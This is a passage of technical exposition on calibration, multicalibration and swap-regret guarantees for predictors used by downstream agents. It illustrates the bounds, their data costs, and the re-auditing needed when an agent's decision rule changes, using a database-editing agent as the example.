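On a fixed dataset, each patch can move cases from one event to another. Online, the algorithm makes one prediction for each case and never revises it. It chooses that prediction after accounting for which events each possible prediction would trigger. The minimax argument still works, because a prediction close to the outcome has almost no bias on any event it triggers.

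The events can therefore follow the agent's own rule, whether that is "edit when p_A is at least p_B" or "edit a live database only when p_A is at least 0.8". The builder only needs to be able to calculate, before each prediction, what the agent would do in response to it.

### How small the bias becomes

The proof adds up two errors. The choice of prediction in round t keeps the expected weighted bias below about 1/t, which adds up to about ln T over T rounds. The weighting method keeps any single total from getting far ahead of the weighted one. If event E occurs T_E times, the gap between them is at most of order

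ln N + √(T_E · ln N), with N = 2d|E|T,

where d is the number of coordinates and |E| is the number of events on the list. Noarov and colleagues summarize the resulting average bias on an event as being of order

ln(d|E|T) / √T_E.

For 2 coordinates, 2 events and 20,000 rounds, the logarithm is ln(80,000), or about 11.3. If an event occurs in 10,000 of those rounds, the bound is 11.3/100, or about 0.11. The more detailed form above gives about 0.036. Both figures leave out constant factors that the theorem doesn't specify, so they show how the bound scales and are not guarantees for a real system.

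Going from two events to two million raises the summary form's bound on bias only from 0.11 to 0.25. Rare events are a bigger problem. For an event that occurs 100 times, the summary form gives 1.1, which is useless because the bias can't exceed 1, and the detailed form gives 0.47. Older weighting methods would do worse still, because they allow a total bias of order √T, about 141 here, on every event, however rarely it occurs.

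The bound applies after every round if the builder sets an upper limit on T in advance. But it covers only the rounds already played, so a builder who stops updating the predictor has no guarantee for the next case.

### Swap regret for one agent and for many

The earlier argument for a fixed distribution carries over to a sequence, with the same factor of 2L. If B_a is the largest total bias, over all coordinates, in the rounds where the agent takes action a, the average swap regret per round is at most

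(2L/T) · Σ_a B_a.

Each B_a is of order √(n_a · ln N), where n_a is the number of times the agent takes action a, plus a smaller term. The n_a add up to T, and for a fixed total, the sum of their square roots is largest when all K actions are equally common. So Σ_a √n_a ≤ √(KT), and the swap regret is at most of order

2L · √(K · ln N / T).

For the database agent, with two actions and 20,000 rounds, this is about 0.07, again without constants.

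When the list includes the selection events of several agents, each agent's regret still depends only on the bias on its own K events. The other agents affect it only through the logarithm, because N grows with the length of the list. With 1,000 agents that have different utilities and two actions each, the bound rises from about 0.07 to 0.09. Computing time grows much faster, because the algorithm has to track every event.

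The same method works within groups. If the builder splits each selection event into live databases and others, the agent has low swap regret measured on the live ones separately, although the bound depends on how many live databases it has encountered.

### The outcome of every action

The algorithm needs the outcome of every action in every round, including the actions the agent didn't take. A weather forecaster has this information because her listeners' actions don't affect the weather, but the database agent sees only the outcome of the action it took. After an edit, the algorithm can't update the bias of p_B on the edit event, and the swap regret bound relies on that bias to compare edits with rebuilds.

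The algorithm can make predicted values match actual values on average only for the chosen action, unless the builder tries both actions on copies, as an auditor might.

The outcome must also not depend on the prediction drawn in the same round. A traffic forecast that sends drivers onto another road breaks this condition, unless the coordinates describe what would happen under each response.

### One probability and unknown agents

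A public forecaster can't list her listeners' utilities. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) gives a method that works without them, but it bounds only external regret, which is a weaker guarantee than bounding swap regret. External regret is what an agent could have gained by taking the best fixed action in every round, whereas swap regret allows a different substitute for each action. For a yes-or-no outcome, the paper's algorithm keeps every agent's external regret over T rounds to the order of 1/√T per round.

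They measure forecasts by the largest regret under any bounded proper scoring rule. A proper scoring rule is a penalty that a forecaster minimizes, on average, by reporting the true probability. When an agent best responds to forecasts, its payoffs define such a rule, so forecasts that have low regret under all the rules are good for every such agent.

Forecasts can have zero U-calibration error and still be badly calibrated. Hu and Wu give an example in which the forecast is 1/4 in half of the rounds, where the outcome is always 0, and 3/4 in the other half, where it is always 1. Suppose each forecast is the probability that an edit is safe, and an agent gets 1 for a safe edit and 0.8 for handing the job to a person. The agent hands over every job and averages 0.8, which is the best it can do with a single action. It would average 0.9 if it edited whenever the forecast was 3/4 and handed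 over the other jobs.

Roth and Shi (2024), in *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents*, obtained low swap regret without the list. When the prediction is a single probability, the predictions that lead an agent to a given action form an interval, whatever the agent's utility. They therefore run the algorithm of Noarov and colleagues with every interval on a grid as an event. With T = 20,000 rounds and a grid spacing of 1/√T, there are about 10,000 intervals. This number is acceptable because the bias grows only with its logarithm. Keeping the bias small on every interval amounts to keeping the cutoff calibration error small. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* notes that the resulting bound on swap regret grows in proportion to the number of actions.

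Hu and Wu removed that dependence for yes-or-no outcomes with an algorithm that keeps the calibration decision loss (CDL) after T rounds to the order of ln T/√T. Ignoring constants, their bound at 20,000 rounds is smaller than Roth and Shi's for agents with more than about three actions.

The CDL can shrink faster than the ECE because most small biases don't change a decision. Suppose a forecaster uses 100 equally spaced values 100 times each, and each outcome occurs with the probability she forecasts. By chance, the observed frequency at a value near 0.5 will typically be off by about 0.05, and the ECE will be about 0.03. An agent with a threshold of 0.5 is affected only where the forecast and the frequency fall on opposite sides of it. This usually happens only among the ten or so values nearest to 0.5, and the agent loses less than about 0.05 at each, so its average loss is below 0.005.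 An agent with more actions has more thresholds, but bounded payoffs limit the total stakes across them.

### Several predictions and unknown agents

The database agent compares two probabilities, which makes the problem harder. Kleinberg and colleagues show that forecasts can be well calibrated for each of several outcomes separately and still have a large U-calibration error. Their algorithm for K possible outcomes has regret of order K/√T per round. Its guarantee is also weaker than the one for yes-or-no outcomes, because it limits each agent's expected regret but not the expected regret of whichever agent turns out to do worst.

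For two coordinates, an action's region is a convex polygon, so Roth and Shi use every convex polygon on a grid as an event. On a grid with spacing ε, the logarithm of the number of polygons is of order ε^(−2/3). The bias is then roughly √(ε^(−2/3)/T) from the number of events plus ε from rounding. These terms balance at ε = T^(−3/8), so the bias shrinks more slowly than for one probability. The algorithm must also go through all the polygons, whose number grows exponentially with a power of T.

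*Improved Multi-Dimensional Forecasting for Swap Regret* (Rivkin, Deo-Campo Vuong and colleagues, 2026) replaces the polygons with triangles. An agent with K actions divides the square of possible predictions into K polygons, and a planar map of K regions has only about K borders. A number of triangles proportional to K is therefore enough to build all the polygons, so a predictor with little bias on every triangle also has little bias on the polygons. A grid also has far fewer triangles than polygons. For two actions and 20,000 rounds, the bound falls from about 0.15 to 0.03, ignoring constants. The computing time per round is now polynomial in T but still far from practical, because the proof uses a grid spacing of 1/T², which for 20,000 rounds means about 10^17 possible predictions.

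With more coordinates, listing convex regions becomes impractical. Roth and Shi list utilities on a grid instead, but two almost identical utilities can lead to different actions on the same forecasts, so they assume that agents use a smooth best response. Rivkin and colleagues drop this assumption. They consider every way an agent with K actions could divide the grid of predictions, and control the total bias over all K regions of each division. If the grid has n points, there are at most (nK²)^(K(d+1)) divisions. The logarithm of this number is manageable even though the list is enormous.

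The table gives the order of the average regret per round. The entry for smooth responses omits logarithms and factors that depend on d and K.

| Method | Prediction | What it limits | Order of regret | What the builder must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noarov and colleagues | d coordinates | Swap regret | √(K ln N / T) | Every agent's utility |
| Kleinberg and colleagues | One probability | External regret | 1/√T | Nothing about the agents |
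| Roth and Shi | One coordinate | Swap regret | K√(ln T / T) | Nothing about the agents |
| Hu and Wu | One probability | Swap regret | ln T / √T | Nothing about the agents |
| Roth and Shi | Two coordinates | Swap regret | K√(ln T) / T^(3/8) | Nothing about the agents |
| Rivkin and colleagues | Two coordinates | Swap regret | √(K ln T / T) | Nothing about the agents |
| Roth and Shi | More than two coordinates | Swap regret under smooth responses | T^(−1/3) | The largest number of actions |
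| Rivkin and colleagues | d coordinates | Swap regret | d√(K ln T / T) | The largest number of actions |

Rivkin and colleagues' rate for two coordinates matches, up to the logarithm, the best rate that one agent could achieve with a private algorithm built around its own utility. With high probability, their bounds also hold for all agents with K actions at once, including the agent that does worst on the actual sequence.

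When there are several coordinates, the bound on swap regret may have to depend on the number of actions. Rivkin and colleagues construct an agent with about as many actions as there are rounds, whose swap regret is small only if the ECE is small. So if the number of coordinates is fixed, a bound that shrank like a fixed power of 1/T over T rounds, for any number of actions, would also give a breakthrough in full calibration.

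Full calibration protects agents with any number of actions, but it takes far longer to achieve. Rivkin and colleagues report that, for predictions with d coordinates, the classic method needs about (1/ε)^(d+2) rounds to reach an error of ε, and a 2025 algorithm by Peng needs about d^(1/ε²). With 1,000 coordinates and an error of 0.1, Peng's algorithm reduces the number of rounds from about 10^1002 to about 10^300, ignoring constants.

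## What the guarantees cost in data and computation

The amount of data a guarantee needs depends mainly on the tolerance ε, the largest error the builder will accept. For calibration, the error is the ECE. For multicalibration, it is the largest value, over all groups g, of

Σ_v |E[g(x) · 1[p(x) = v] · (v − y)]|,

which is an ECE that counts only the group's cases. It weights each bias by the group's share of all cases, so if live databases are a fifth of the total, an average bias of at most 0.05 on them requires ε = 0.01.

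The table compares the guarantees at that tolerance. It omits constants and most logarithms, so the last column is only a guide to their relative requirements.

| Guarantee | Data | Order of cases or rounds | At ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration of one probability | Fixed dataset | 1/ε² | 10,000 |
| No bias on N listed events | Fixed dataset | (ln N)/ε² | 23,000 for 10 events |
| Multicalibration, G groups, with G fixed | Fixed dataset | At most 2^G/ε² | 80,000 for 3 groups |
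| Multicalibration, number of groups grows with 1/ε | Fixed dataset | 1/ε³ | 1,000,000 |
| Multicalibration of d predictions together | Fixed dataset | 1/ε^(d+2) | 100 million for 2 predictions |
| Calibration of one probability | Online | Between 1/ε^2.19 and slightly under 1/ε³ | 24,000 to 1,000,000 |
| Multicalibration, 3 groups that depend on the prediction | Online | 1/ε³ | 1,000,000 |
| Full calibration of d predictions | Online | At most the smaller of (1/ε)^(d+2) and d^(1/ε²) | 10^24 for 10 predictions |

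### Calibration and listed events

On a fixed dataset, calibration alone takes little data and computation because a builder can achieve it by estimating the average outcome and forecasting that for every case. Estimating it takes about 18,000 cases, instead of the 10,000 in the table, with the constants from Hoeffding's bound and a 5% chance of failure.

Calibrating a useful predictor takes more data. Suppose it outputs m equally common values, and the builder replaces each one with the average outcome among the n/m cases that share it. The typical chance error in each average is at most ½√(m/n). Errors at different values don't cancel in the ECE, so the ECE can also be about ½√(m/n). Keeping it below 0.01 takes 25,000 cases for ten values and 250,000 for a hundred.

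A selection event needs only one average to be right, however many prediction values it covers, and as in an audit, the number of events N enters only through its logarithm. Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, prove that about (ln N)/ε² cases are enough to learn a predictor of one probability that satisfies

|E[a(x, p(x)) · (p(x) − y)]| ≤ ε

for N tests a, each of which gives every case a weight between −1 and 1. The group functions of a known rule are tests of this kind. Ten of them take about 23,000 cases, less than a tenth of the cost of calibrating a hundred values, and a million take about 138,000.

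Omniprediction also reduces to a list of tests, some of which check the predictions above each threshold while others check the competing rules. If 1,000 tests cover the competitors, this requires about 115,000 cases. But this approach works only if the builder has such a list. When utilities depend on m features of the outcome, even verifying a predictor for every agent that best responds can take on the order of √m cases.

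### Multicalibration for a few groups and for many

A few groups add little to the data and computation needed. Three groups divide the cases into at most eight combinations, such as "live, large and not urgent". The builder can estimate the average outcome in each combination and use it as the prediction. This takes about 8/ε² cases, by the same arithmetic as for prediction values.

The number of combinations can double with each new group. At ε = 0.01, seven groups can produce 128 combinations, which would require 1.28 million cases. A method that requires 1/ε³ cases would then need fewer, at 1 million.

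*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) describes a method that passes the dataset one case at a time to the online algorithm of Noarov and colleagues. The algorithm's events are all the combinations of a group with one of K narrow bands of predictions. To predict a new case, the method picks one round at random and uses the prediction rule from that round. Rounding to K bands adds an error of about 1/K, and chance adds about √(K/T) after T cases. The two errors are about equal when K is about T^(1/3). Each is then about T^(−1/3), so reaching an error of ε takes about 1/ε³ cases.

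The number of cases required grows only logarithmically with the number of groups. Earlier methods had much weaker guarantees. Converted to the same measure of error, their bounds are on the order of 1/ε⁷ cases for the first multicalibration algorithm (10¹⁴ at ε = 0.01) and 1/ε¹⁰ for the boosting method of Globus-Harris and colleagues (10²⁰). These are upper bounds from the proofs, and the algorithms may need far fewer cases on real data.

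### Why many groups make the predictor learn the truth

The same paper proves that no method can do better than 1/ε³, apart from logarithmic factors, when the number of groups can grow with 1/ε. The proof uses m equally common types of database, numbered from the most dangerous to the safest, where m is roughly 1/ε. The true probability t(i) that an edit is safe rises with i. For each type, a hidden bit moves t(i) up or down by an amount of order 1/m.

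Because t(i) rises with i, for any prediction v there is a type j such that v is too high for types 1 to j and too low for the rest. Without groups, the two kinds of error could cancel. If "types 1 to j" and "types above j" are both groups, the bias on each must be small among the cases with prediction v. Within each group, all of these errors have the same sign, so a small bias means the errors are small. The predictor therefore has to output nearly the true probability for most cases.

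This would require a separate pair of groups for every possible j. The proof uses far fewer groups, a power of log m, because weighted sums of a few well-chosen groups approximate all the pairs. The approximation increases the error by a factor of log m.

A predictor this accurate reveals the hidden bits. At ε = 0.01 there are about 100 bits to learn. Distinguishing a probability of 0.50 from one of 0.51 takes on the order of 10,000 cases, and cases of one type give no information about other types, so learning all the bits takes about 100 × 10,000 = 1,000,000 cases. The actual proof is based on the number of possible settings of the bits, which grows exponentially with m, and uses an inequality from information theory to show that identifying the right setting takes about m³ cases.

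This is a worst case, and it depends on the groups. Globus-Harris and colleagues observed that a constant forecast is nearly calibrated on a large number of random groups, so being calibrated on a long list of groups doesn't always require the predictor to learn the true probabilities.

### Predictors that toss coins

The method that picks a round at random may give two identical cases different predictions. Noarov and Roth object that this makes a predictor harder to audit and its results harder to reproduce. It also creates a new opportunity for selection.

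In one example, there are two equally common types of case. The outcome is always 0 for the first type and always 1 for the second. On the first type, the predictor outputs 1/3 with probability 2/3, and 2/3 otherwise. On the second, it does the reverse. This predictor is perfectly calibrated. But an agent that asks for ten predictions for each case and keeps the highest will see 2/3 in about 99% of cases, and the outcome is 1 in only about half of those.

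Tossing the coins once, in advance, and keeping the results does not solve the problem in this example, because a predictor that always gives the same type the same value, either 1/3 or 2/3, has an ECE of at least 1/6.

Tossing the coins in advance does no harm if no case recurs, and the builder can estimate a case's average outcome directly if it recurs very often. Cases that recur at rates in between are harder. At ε = 0.01, again ignoring constants, tossing the coins in advance is safe for cases that each make up less than a millionth of the total. Estimating an average to within 0.01 takes 10,000 occurrences, so with a million cases, direct estimation works only for those that make up at least 1%.

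Noarov and Roth close the gap with confidence intervals. Their method counts how often each case occurs in one part of the data and calculates an interval for its average outcome. The interval is narrow for common cases and runs from 0 to 1 for rare ones. The online algorithm may choose only predictions near the interval, so the more common a case is, the less its prediction can vary and the less the result of its coin toss matters. A final step fixes one coin toss for each small region of cases.

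The resulting predictor is deterministic and needs about 1/ε³ cases, as many as the best randomized predictors. The best earlier guarantee for a deterministic predictor required about 1/ε⁶ cases, or 10^12 at ε = 0.01. At least in theory, builders therefore no longer have to choose between consistent answers and using as little data as possible.

### Several predictions at once

The database agent uses two predictions, and requiring calibration for every pair of values within every group takes many more cases than calibrating one prediction. With 100 values for each prediction there are 10,000 pairs, and chance errors at all of them add up in the ECE. The number of cases needed rises from 1/ε³ to 1/ε⁴, which is 100 million at ε = 0.01. For d predictions it is 1/ε^(d+2). Checking the two actions' selection events avoids this growth because each event pools thousands of pairs.

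*Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) finds the same growth when a predictor describes one outcome in several ways. For example, a hospital might want to predict the average, variance and skewness of a patient's length of stay, where skewness is large when a few patients stay very long.

These predictions have to be calibrated together. Suppose every patient of one type stays exactly one day and every patient of another type stays exactly two. The variance is zero within each type, but 1/4 among all patients if the types are equally common. A predictor that outputs only a variance must output zero for both types to be right within each, which makes it wrong for the two types combined. If it also predicts the average, the two types have different predictions and the conflict disappears.

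For k such properties, where each may depend on the ones before it, Lu and colleagues show that the number of cases needed is 1/ε^(k+2) when k is at least 2, up to logarithmic factors. Predicting an average and a variance together therefore takes as many cases as the database agent's two predictions, or 100 million at ε = 0.01. Adding skewness raises the requirement to 1/ε⁵, or 10 billion cases at the same ε. The number of groups hardly matters, since a million groups would add only about 138,000 cases to the 100 million needed for two properties.

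The proof of the lower bound follows the earlier one, with one hidden bit for each point on a k-dimensional grid. The groups force the predictor to get the properties right in order, because an error in the average, for example, would distort the measured variance.

### Online rates and honest forecasts

In the online setting, even ordinary calibration needs more than 1/ε² rounds to reach an ECE of ε. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) gives the best known bounds on total error, which is the ECE multiplied by the number of rounds T. No method can guarantee a total error below the order of T^0.544, and the best known method achieves slightly less than T^(2/3). The exact rate between these bounds is unknown.

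The paper shows that no method can keep total multicalibration error below the order of T^(2/3) over T rounds, even with just three disjoint groups. The algorithm of Noarov and colleagues achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors.

The proof assumes that the forecaster knows the true chance of rain each morning. Suppose she forecasts for a million days, with 100 different true chances that each apply on 10,000 days. If she announces the true chance every day, the number of wet days at each value will typically differ from the expected number by about 40, just by luck. Over 100 values the differences add up to about 4,000, and dividing by the million days gives an ECE of about 0.004.

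A forecaster can reduce her calibration error by misreporting probabilities. If there have been 40 too few wet days among those she forecast at 60%, she can start saying 60% on days when the true chance is 61%. Each such day makes up 0.01 of a wet day on average, so 4,000 of them make up the shortfall on average. The best methods for ordinary calibration use such cancellations to get the error below T^(2/3).

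The three groups take this option away. For a small margin η, they contain the days when

- the forecast is at least η above the true chance,
- the forecast is at least η below it,
- the forecast is within η of it.

The 4,000 dishonest days fall in the second group. Every forecast there is too low, so the errors add up to about 40 instead of canceling. The honest days at 60% are in the third group, where the original shortfall of 40 remains.

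In general, each dishonest day adds at least η to the error on one of the first two groups. The proof sets η to a small multiple of √(m/T), where m is the number of distinct true probabilities. If a fixed share of days is dishonest, the total error is of order ηT, and therefore of order √(mT). If most days are honest, luck alone produces m errors of size √(T/m), which also add up to √(mT). With m = T^(1/3), both totals are of order T^(2/3).

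An agent can create groups like these without intending to test the predictor, for instance by editing a database only when the new prediction exceeds an older safety score by some margin. The lower bound applies if the predictor must be calibrated at every value within such groups. A predictor that only has to be unbiased on each group as a whole has an easier task, with total error that grows roughly as √T.

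The lower bound does not apply to a fixed number of groups that depend only on the features. The forecaster knows which groups a case belongs to before she makes a prediction, so she can run a separate calibration algorithm for each combination of groups and pass the case to the right one. Each group is a union of combinations, so its error is at most the sum of theirs. If one algorithm has a total error of T^(2/3), the eight algorithms for three groups have a combined error of at most 8 · (T/8)^(2/3), which is twice as large. The total still grows with T at the same rate as for ordinary calibration.

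If membership depends on the prediction, the forecaster can't tell which algorithm to use until she has made the prediction. If the number of feature-based groups grows with T, the number of combinations can grow too fast for this method. The paper proves that on the order of (log T)³ feature-based groups are enough to bring back the T^(2/3) limit, up to logarithms. If the number of groups grows with T more slowly than this, the best rate is unknown.

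### Full calibration in many dimensions

On a fixed dataset, a constant vector easily achieves full calibration. But *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* cites a 2024 result by Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum that fully calibrating an existing predictor without raising its squared error takes a number of cases that grows exponentially with the number of classes.

The classic online methods have the same problem. *High dimensional online calibration in polynomial time* (Peng, 2025) solves it for predictions of which of d outcomes will occur. For a fixed ε, the number of rounds the method needs grows only as a power of d.

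The method has about (ln d)/ε² sub-forecasters and follows one of them at random each day. Each sub-forecaster predicts the frequencies of the outcomes over a recent window, and the windows range from very short to very long. A sub-forecaster does badly if the frequencies change within its window, but then the outcomes are more predictable within parts of the window than over the whole. Predictability can't keep rising as the windows get shorter, so at most window lengths the frequencies must be fairly stable.

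Each window is about 1/ε⁴ times as long as the next shorter one, which is why the number of rounds is as large as d^(1/ε²). Ignoring constants and logarithms in the exponent, this improves on the classic bound at ε = 0.1 only if there are more than about 240 coordinates, and at ε = 0.01 only if there are more than about 22,000. For an agent with ten actions, the classic bound is still better, but it is too large to be practical.

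*High-Dimensional Calibration from Swap Regret* (Fishelson, Golowich and colleagues, 2025) analyses a nearly identical method and extends it to other kinds of prediction. If the predictions are vectors of length at most 1 and the error is the ordinary distance between vectors, the number of rounds needed doesn't depend on d, but it is still about e^(1/ε²), or roughly 10^43 at ε = 0.1.

Lower bounds limit how far a better algorithm could reduce these numbers. Peng shows that at least d^(c·log(1/ε)) rounds are necessary for some constant c, up to smaller factors. Fishelson and colleagues prove that the number of rounds must grow exponentially with a power of 1/ε when d is large enough. They use the fact that an agent who best responds to fully calibrated forecasts has little swap regret. In some decision problems, any method needs exponentially many rounds to achieve low swap regret, so producing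 calibrated forecasts must take exponentially many rounds too.

These lower bounds are far below the upper ones. Fishelson and colleagues' lower bound is e^(c·ε^(−1/6)) rounds for a small constant c, provided d is large enough. This rules out any method whose number of rounds is a fixed power of both d and 1/ε. But at ε = 0.01, ε^(−1/6) is only about 2.2, so the bound doesn't rule out any realistic number of rounds.

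### Finding the biased group

A builder may have enough data to detect every bias and still be unable to find one. Suppose each case has 1,000 random yes-or-no features. Each subset of the features defines a group, which contains the cases where an odd number of those features are "yes". The predictor outputs 0.5 for every case, but for one hidden subset, the outcome is 1 in 90% of the cases in its group and in 10% of the others.

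There are 2^1000 groups, but Hoeffding's bound depends only on the logarithm of that number. About 35,000 cases are enough to estimate the weighted bias on every group to within 0.1, and the bias on the hidden group is 0.2. Trying the groups one by one would take longer than the age of the universe, and no known shortcut makes the search practical. Computer scientists call this problem learning parity with noise, and some proposed encryption schemes depend on its difficulty.

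The example reflects a general equivalence between finding groups on which a predictor is biased and learning to predict the outcome. When a predictor outputs 0.5 for every case, any group on which it is biased gives a rule for guessing the outcome better than chance. A program that could always find such a group in a given class could therefore find a better-than-chance rule whenever the class contains one. Learning theorists call this task weak agnostic learning, and it is intractable for many rich classes of rules.

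The equivalence also helps the builder, because she can search for biased groups with a program that learns well on her data. She trains it to predict the errors y − p(x), and any success reveals a group on which p is biased. The regressions, boosted trees and gradient searches in the correction methods above all work this way. They are heuristics, so a search that finds nothing rules out bias only in the groups that learner can find.

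Short lists of groups avoid the problem. Noarov and Roth show that their deterministic predictor can be trained in polynomial time, and Lu and colleagues give conditions under which the same is true for several properties. But both start from an explicit list of groups, which is impossible to write out when there are 2^1000 of them. Peng's forecaster needs very little computation each day, so with many coordinates the obstacle is the number of days. Peng also cites a 2012 proof that, under a standard assumption about computational difficulty, a forecaster who doesn't randomize can't efficiently achieve even a relaxed form of high-dimensional calibration to high accuracy.

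### Which costs matter to a builder

Suppose the database agent handles 100 jobs a day and its builder learns the outcome of each one. She collects 10,000 cases in 100 days and 23,000 in about eight months. A million cases would take 27 years, and 100 million would take more than 2,700. A company whose models make millions of predictions a day may collect a million cases in a morning, so it is more likely to be limited by the search for groups than by the amount of data.

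The figure of a million is a worst case, and real groups may be much easier. In Hansen and colleagues' tests on tabular data, neural networks gained little from a separate correction for groups. The online lower bounds come from sequences designed to be difficult. These bounds matter most when an opponent can choose the agent's cases.

The 1/ε² factor in the number of samples needed for listed events is harder to avoid, because estimating even one average to within ε takes about 1/ε² samples when outcomes are noisy. Collecting enough outcomes takes longer for rare actions. If the agent deletes a database once a day, its own logs would take more than 20 years to accumulate the 7,500 outcomes that the earlier audit needed for each action.

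## Using the predictor after the rule or the world has changed

A builder who has patched and audited a predictor knows that it is unbiased on the selection events of one rule, over cases like those in her data. Owners later give their agents new options, and the agents' jobs change. An agent's logs also don't show what other actions would have done, and some predictors come from companies that profit from the agent's decisions.

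### A new option for the agent

The repaired predictor for the four types of database has no bias on the events defined by an agent's choice to edit or rebuild. Suppose the owner now also lets the agent hand a job to a person for a fixed payoff of 0.57. The agent does so whenever the predictions for editing and rebuilding are both below 0.57.

| Type | Repaired prediction | True values | Old choice | New choice | Predicted value | Actual value |
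|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | (0.400, 0.600) | (0.4, 0.6) | Rebuild | Rebuild | 0.600 | 0.60 |
| Simple | (0.622, 0.578) | (0.8, 0.8) | Edit | Edit | 0.622 | 0.80 |
| Tangled | (0.422, 0.378) | (0.2, 0.2) | Edit | Hand over | 0.570 | 0.57 |
| Busy | (0.556, 0.444) | (0.6, 0.4) | Edit | Hand over | 0.570 | 0.57 |

The agent now edits only simple databases. The predictor gives these edits a 62% chance of being safe, but 80% of them are. The agent hands over the busy databases, although editing them would be worth 0.60. The predictor hasn't changed, but its errors on simple, tangled and busy databases used to cancel within one selection event, and the new option has split that event in two.

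A new audit would find the bias, and one round of patching would remove it. The prediction for simple databases becomes (0.8, 0.8). Tangled and busy databases share a correction, which lowers their prediction for editing by 0.089. The agent then gets the value it expects from every action, but it still hands over the busy databases, because their prediction for editing has dropped from 0.556 to 0.467. To fix that, the builder would have to correct busy databases as a separate group.

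Four kinds of change call for a new audit.

| Change | Effect on the selection events |
|---|---|
| A new action | It takes cases away from the old actions, as in the example |
| A new threshold or payoff | Cases near the old boundary move to another action |
| More candidates to choose from | The winner has beaten more rivals, so its prediction is more likely to be too high |
| A new source of information | The agent treats cases with the same prediction differently |

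The owner can find out how much a rule change matters before she collects any outcomes by running the old and new rules on the same recent cases and counting how often they disagree. A prediction can be wrong by at most 1, so if the rules disagree in a share s of cases, the bias on any event, weighted by the event's frequency, changes by at most s. In the example they disagree on half of all cases, and the old audit is nearly worthless. If they disagree on one case in a thousand, the weighted bias from the old audit is still accurate to within 0.001, but the unweighted bias on a rare action could change completely.

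No new audit is necessary if every new event is a union of old ones, because a predictor that is unbiased on two events is unbiased on their union. If a new audit is necessary, an auditor who kept the outcomes of both actions for each case can sort the same cases by the new rule instead of collecting new data.

Zhuang and colleagues found the effect of extra candidates in a verifier that scored answers to test problems, and the effect may be different for an agent's actions. To compare predicted with actual value for a working agent, its owner has to log the predicted value of every available action before the agent acts, then log the action it takes and the outcome.

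### Acting on a predictor that is only partly calibrated

An owner who buys predictions may be unable to have them corrected for her agent's rule. She may know only that they are right on average, either overall or within each of ten bins. Kiyani and colleagues work out how a cautious agent should act on such a partial guarantee.

They describe the guarantee by a set H of test functions, and require

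E[h(p(x)) · (y − p(x))] = 0 for every h in H.

Let q(v) be the average outcome among cases with prediction v. The agent doesn't know q, but the guarantee rules out some possibilities. Write Q for the functions that remain. The robust rule is the function σ from predictions to actions that achieves

max over σ of min over q in Q of E[u(σ(p(x)), q(p(x)))].

The robust rule gives the agent the highest average utility it can guarantee, whichever q in Q is true. If H contains every function, the predictor is fully calibrated, Q contains only q(v) = v, and the robust rule is the best response. If H is empty, Q contains every possible q, and the agent should ignore the predictions.

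With bins, the agent replaces each prediction with the average prediction in its bin and best responds to that average. If the owner knows only that the original predictor for the four types of database, before its repair, is right on average over all cases, there is one bin, with an average prediction of (0.5, 0.5). The agent then always edits and is safe 50% of the time, compared with 45% when it trusted the individual predictions.

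The main theorem concerns decision calibration. If H includes the agent's own selection events, the best response is a robust rule, whatever other tests H contains. This is because decision calibration fixes the average outcome on each event, so with linear utilities the best response earns the same amount, E[u(δ(p(x)), p(x))], under every q in Q. Q includes the case where the predictions are exactly right, and in that case any other rule σ earns E[u(σ(p(x)), p(x))]. That is no more than the best response earns, so σ can't have a better worst case.

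By the theorem, an agent that knows only that the predictor is decision calibrated can't safely improve on the best response, though a better rule may exist. One did in the earlier example, where the predictor gave small busy databases (0.8, 0.5) and large ones (0.8, 0.3). The predictor was decision calibrated and the best response was safe on 80% of the busy databases, but rebuilding the small ones would have raised this to 85%. The agent couldn't have known that from decision calibration alone. If the predictions were exactly right, rebuilding the small ones would lower the figure to 65%, and in the worst case the guarantee allows, to 30%. The best response is safe on 80% in all of these cases.

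Kiyani and colleagues also cover predictors that are only nearly decision calibrated. If the weighted bias vector on each of K events has length at most ε, the best response's worst case is within KLε of the best possible, where L limits how fast utility changes with the outcome. For an agent with three actions (edit, rebuild or hand over), L = 1 and ε = 0.02, the gap is at most 0.06. They prove that decision calibration is enough, but not that a weaker condition would fail. Their October 2025 preprint called decision calibration a "minimal" threshold, but the version published at ICLR 2026 omits that word.

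### A guarantee that comes with ordinary training

Many models satisfy a partial guarantee that nobody asked for. If engineers train a model with a linear last layer to minimize squared error, then at the minimum, multiplying all its predictions by 1 + t can't reduce the error. Setting the derivative at t = 0 to zero gives

E[p(x) · (y − p(x))] = 0.

This holds for the data the model was trained on, and approximately for new cases of the same kind.

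The guarantee is weak. Suppose a model predicts that editing is safe with probability 0.4 on half of all databases and 0.8 on the other half. The agent earns 1 for a safe edit, 0 for an unsafe one, and 0.57 for handing the job over. If q(p) is the actual fraction of edits that are safe when the prediction is p, the condition becomes 0.4·q(0.4) + 0.8·q(0.8) = 0.8. The agent's best response to the predictions is to edit at 0.8 and hand over at 0.4, which should earn 0.685 on average. But the condition also allows edits to be safe every time at 0.4 and only half the time at 0.8. The agent would then earn 0.535 on average, less than if it handed over every job.

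Under the theorem, the agent should best respond to the least favourable frequencies that satisfy the condition. These are 0.57 and 0.715 here, so the agent should edit at 0.8, while at 0.4 the two choices are equally good. The theorem doesn't specify how to break this tie, but the agent's guarantee depends on it. An agent that edits at 0.8 and tosses a fair coin at 0.4 earns 0.6425 whatever the true frequencies are, while one that never randomizes can guarantee at most 0.57. The general proof exchanges the order of the maximum and the minimum, which is valid for a short list of actions only if the agent may randomize. The theorem on decision calibration doesn't depend on this step.

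Kiyani and colleagues tested the robust rule for this guarantee on two public datasets, with a small neural network as the predictor. In one, the agent sets the capacity of a bicycle-sharing scheme at 0.8, 1.0 or 1.2 times the normal level. In the other, it chooses one of three levels of investment in housing. They measured average utility on held-out data, and again after changing the outcomes to harm one of the two rules as much as the guarantee allows.

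| Outcomes | Bicycles: best response | Bicycles: robust rule | Housing: best response | Housing: robust rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real data | 0.474 | 0.463 | 0.216 | 0.207 |
| Worst case for the robust rule | 0.402 | 0.410 | 0.160 | 0.164 |
| Worst case for the best response | 0.393 | 0.412 | 0.155 | 0.166 |

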